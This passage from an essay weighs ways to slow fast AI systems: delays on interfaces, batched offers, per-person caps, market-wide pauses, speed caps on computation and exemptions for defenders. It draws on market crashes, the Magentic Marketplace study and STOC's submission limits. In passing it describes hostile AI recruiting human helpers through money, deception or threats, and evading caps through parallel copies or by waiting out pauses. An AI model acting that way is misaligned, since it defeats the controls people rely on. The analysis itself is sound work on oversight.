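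Suppose a line of research needs 20 successive rounds of experiments, each lasting three months. The work takes five years no matter how many copies of the AI are doing it. A mandated week between rounds would add 20 weeks, or about 8%. A delay at every step long enough to matter would slow medical research as much as dangerous research. A delay makes more sense at a specific step, such as an order for custom-made DNA, where the supplier can check what the customer wants to build.

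### When agents take the first offer

Reaction speed can also decide a contest that nobody intended as a race. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for restaurants and building contractors for customers, and other agents represented the businesses. The shopping agents could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The experiments used either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses.

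The agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. Even in the least extreme case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, they chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses would gain more from replying sooner than from improving what they sell. The strongest models showed little preference for businesses near the top of search results, so the bias seems to come from accepting an offer before the others arrive.

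These rates don't measure how much better a late offer would have to be to win. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may favor early offers less. If an agent does favor early offers, a uniform delay would change nothing, since the offers would still arrive in the same order.

The marketplace could help by batching offers, holding them all until a minute after the request and then delivering them together in random order. A business would then only need to answer within that minute. The random order matters because at least one smaller model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third business on a list of identical ones 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

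A fast seller could respond by opening more shops, much as traders send copies of an order to beat a random delay. If buyers chose among shops at random, a company with 20 shops would win 91% of the time against two rivals with one each. Having more options may also impair the buyer's judgment. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents 100 search results instead of three, the value their customers received fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

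### Caps on totals and on people

A marketplace could stop the company with 20 storefronts by allowing each owner one offer per request. This total cap limits parallel action directly, but the marketplace has to know who owns each storefront.

If six channels each have the same limit, someone using all six can reach six times that limit. Enforcing a cap on the total requires somebody who can see all six. In 2020 and early 2021, for example, Archegos, a private investment firm, used money borrowed from several banks to bet on the same few shares. Each bank limited its own dealings with Archegos but couldn't see what the others were lending, and Archegos misled them about it. By March 2021 its bets had grown to about $160 billion, and when the shares fell, the banks lost more than $10 billion. A total cap would need a central record of everyone's business, and it would also restrict honest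 parties who happen to be large.

AI makes it harder to say what counts as one party. A million copies of the same model may act for a million unrelated customers. A limit on each customer would not stop behavior the copies share, such as a rush to accept the first offer, while a limit on each developer would make all those customers share one allowance.

Conferences have begun to limit how many papers each person can submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five submissions to its 2027 edition and requires a video of an author explaining each paper. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions each, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. At five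 papers each, as few as 333 people could have written them. The limit therefore restrains one prolific person with a fast model much more than a whole field that has adopted one.

A limit per person fails when false identities are cheap. At the FCC they cost nothing, and one student posed as 7.7 million people. Suppose each identity allows five actions and costs $20 to fake. Then 10,000 actions cost $40,000, which would deter a prankster but not someone with $1 million to gain. If an identity costs $2,000, the same 10,000 actions cost $4 million. The cost of a convincing identity therefore matters as much as the limit.

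Strict checks raise that cost, but they also shut out honest people who lack identity documents, a group the World Bank puts at roughly 850 million. They don't stop someone from renting real identities either. According to Cold Takes, hostile AI systems are likely to recruit human allies with money, deception or threats, and a paid helper can pass a genuine identity check. Requiring the person to do something that takes time, like STOC's video, makes a rented identity more expensive without making a real one much harder to use.

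### Pausing every channel at once

A pause that applies everywhere addresses two problems that total caps do not. The faster side can't avoid it by acting elsewhere, as it could with a delay on a single exchange, and the pause stops all actions without anyone having to identify who sent them.

All US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. They close for the day if it reaches 20%. Trading halted at 7% on four days in March 2020. The fall did not reach 13% on any of those days, but nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

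The crash of May 6, 2010 shows what happens when a pause covers only part of a market. Prices of US shares and of futures on them collapsed within minutes. Aldridge notes that fast trading firms made the crash worse but didn't start it. At 2:45 that afternoon, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in its main share-index future for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares traded elsewhere without a pause, and some kept falling, a few to a penny. The five-second pause gave traders and their programs time to stop reacting to each other, though not enough time for anyone to think through what was happening.

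China's regulators abandoned their version within a week because it worked so badly. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market hit both limits on January 4, the first trading day, and again on January 7, when trading ended less than half an hour after it started. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying it had drawn prices toward the limits.

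The two limits were only two percentage points apart. Once trading resumed, investors who hesitated risked being unable to sell until the next day, so everyone tried to sell first. The six-point gap in the American rule gives people more reason to wait. When people can see a pause coming, they race to act before it, and the faster side wins.

A pause triggered by an AI system's behavior would have the same weakness, and would stop everybody else too. Halting all payments to stop one thief, for example, would also block wages and keep shops from making sales. A general pause therefore suits short emergencies but not routine use. The AI could also resume its plan when the interfaces reopen, unless something had changed in the meantime.

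### Unannounced changes

Unexpected changes disrupt plans made in advance by voiding the parts that relied on the old arrangements, as Drift's change of council members voided the attackers' signatures. The disruption lasts only until the planner adapts. If the slower side would need ten months to make a new plan, a side that thinks 50 times as fast would need about six days, so a change every year would set it back very little.

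Surprises also harm people with honest plans. For more than three years, the Swiss National Bank had kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, and companies and investors had relied on that limit. The bank dropped it without warning on January 15, 2015. The euro fell to about 0.85 francs within minutes before recovering part of the loss. Customers of currency brokers lost more than they had deposited, and at least one broker failed.

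The bank had a good reason for secrecy, since an announcement a week ahead would have let everyone bet against it. But the surprise rewarded quick reaction, and the fast traders got out first. Batching removes the advantage of quick reaction but rewards preparation, which a surprise prevents, so the two work better together. If trading in francs had closed for an hour after the announcement and reopened with a single auction, traders would have gained nothing by being a second ahead.

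### Slowing the AI itself

An AI can still think while it waits on a delayed interface. Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, proposes limiting that thinking. He would limit the computation used to train a model and also cap how fast any one model may compute when it runs, for example at 10 petaflops, or ten million billion calculations a second. He compares controlling an AI without such a speed cap to running a company in which everyone else works at 100 times your speed.

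Aguirre assumes that a model needs 560 trillion calculations to produce one token, a figure based on leaked information about GPT-4. At that rate, a model under the cap could produce about 18 tokens a second, two and a half times the speed of human thought. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs only 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, at least about a thousand times fewer. Under the same cap, GPT-5 could produce 17,000 tokens a second or more, over 20 times as fast as OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, so the cap would not slow today's models.

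Regulators could lower the cap, as Aguirre allows, but efficiency keeps improving. He cites a study that found the computation needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a cap that holds a model to human speed today would let it run at nearly 100 times human speed in five years. Aguirre's alternative, a minimum time between successive computations, would avoid this problem because it limits the pace directly. If the rule allowed seven tokens a second, better algorithms couldn't raise that number, although they could increase the amount of reasoning done per token.

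A speed cap does not limit parallel action. Fifty copies at human speed can do as much work as one copy at 50 times human speed if the work can be divided, as much of planning can. For example, the copies could divide up 2,400 possible offers and prepare a reply to each independently. The cap would slow only long chains of reasoning in which each thought depends on the last. Aguirre concedes that enough connected networks might form a superhuman system anyway, though he expects people to find such a collection easier to manage than one giant model.

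The cap is also the hardest of these measures to put in place. Aguirre's plan relies on the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Large clusters would need a remote custodian's permission to continue computing, and an international agency would eventually check the totals. He expects objections about privacy and surveillance. Chips are also getting cheaper, and he thinks a good consumer graphics card might reach the limit in about a decade. The rule would then have to cover ordinary computers. It would also take the benefits of fast models away from people who use them for harmless work such as writing software.

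### Don't institutions slow AI down already?

Some writers doubt that new delays are needed. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model's abilities in the laboratory matter much less than how quickly people put it to use. Hospitals, courts and companies must first change their procedures, train staff and satisfy regulators, which takes longer for riskier tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a parallel with electric power. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from it because owners had to redesign their buildings and their way of working. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to remain about as good as AI at tasks such as forecasting political events, where chance limits how well anyone can do.

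This fits the lower rows of the interface table well. A faster AI still has to wait for cells to grow, permits to arrive and concrete to set. Amodei expects far more dramatic change but accepts mostly the same obstacles. He disagrees about how quickly AI would find ways around them, and thinks it would increasingly do so.

The waits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe exist because somebody has to decide to adopt a system. A hospital can take ten years to trust an AI with its patients, but a fraudster's AI can write to those patients tomorrow without the hospital's consent. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI are also often slow to respond, so their slowness protects them better from their own mistakes than from other people's actions.

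Delays also do not stay in place, because companies sell ways to remove them. OpenAI, for example, advertises speed as "a competitive advantage." Bansal and colleagues list several new standards that let agents find, talk to and pay each other, including a payment system that Google developed with over 60 organizations, among them Mastercard and PayPal. They describe the goal of such standards as friction-free dealings between agents. Agents that can reach each other directly also do not need an interface that a regulator has slowed.

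Slow channels may in turn depend on fast ones. Aldridge cites a review by European regulators of periodic auctions, a form of batching that ran beside ordinary continuous trading. The review found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their price from elsewhere, and that about 80% of them traded halfway between the prices on continuous markets. The auctions therefore got their prices from markets that hadn't slowed down. If a rule slowed every market, the auctions would have to find prices themselves, which takes longer and may go wrong more often. How easily one slow channel works among fast ones is therefore poor evidence of how well channels would work if all of them were slow.

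### Delaying the defenders

A delay on everyone also slows the automated systems that protect people. In May 2025 the network company Cloudflare blocked a 45-second flood of traffic meant to overwhelm one of its customers. If a rule had delayed every new block by a minute, the attack would have ended before the block took effect. The rule wouldn't have slowed the attackers, because sending traffic to a public address doesn't require anyone's approval.

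The obvious answer is a one-sided delay that exempts protective actions, much as exchanges exempt cancellations. Blocking a connection, freezing an account or reversing a change would take effect at once, while moving money, granting access or installing new code would wait. The exemption would also make the delay more useful. If 10,000 transfers have to wait a day, a program that checks one every eight seconds can examine them all in that time. The same work would take 14 people on duty around the clock.

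Protective actions can do harm. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on customers' Windows computers. The update was meant to help the software recognize new attacks, so the company sent it to everyone at once. About 8.5 million computers crashed, stopping flights and hospital appointments, even though CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Sending it to 1% of the computers first and waiting an hour would have limited the damage to about 85,000 computers. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases afterwards, so most customers now get protection against a new attack slightly later.

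An opponent can also abuse whatever the rule exempts. For example, if reporting fraud freezes a rival's account immediately, an opponent who can send 1,000 false reports at once can still do damage quickly. Making emergency blocks expire after a day unless a person confirms them would limit the harm from each false report. But a person would then have to read every report, and a day isn't long to read 10,000 of them.
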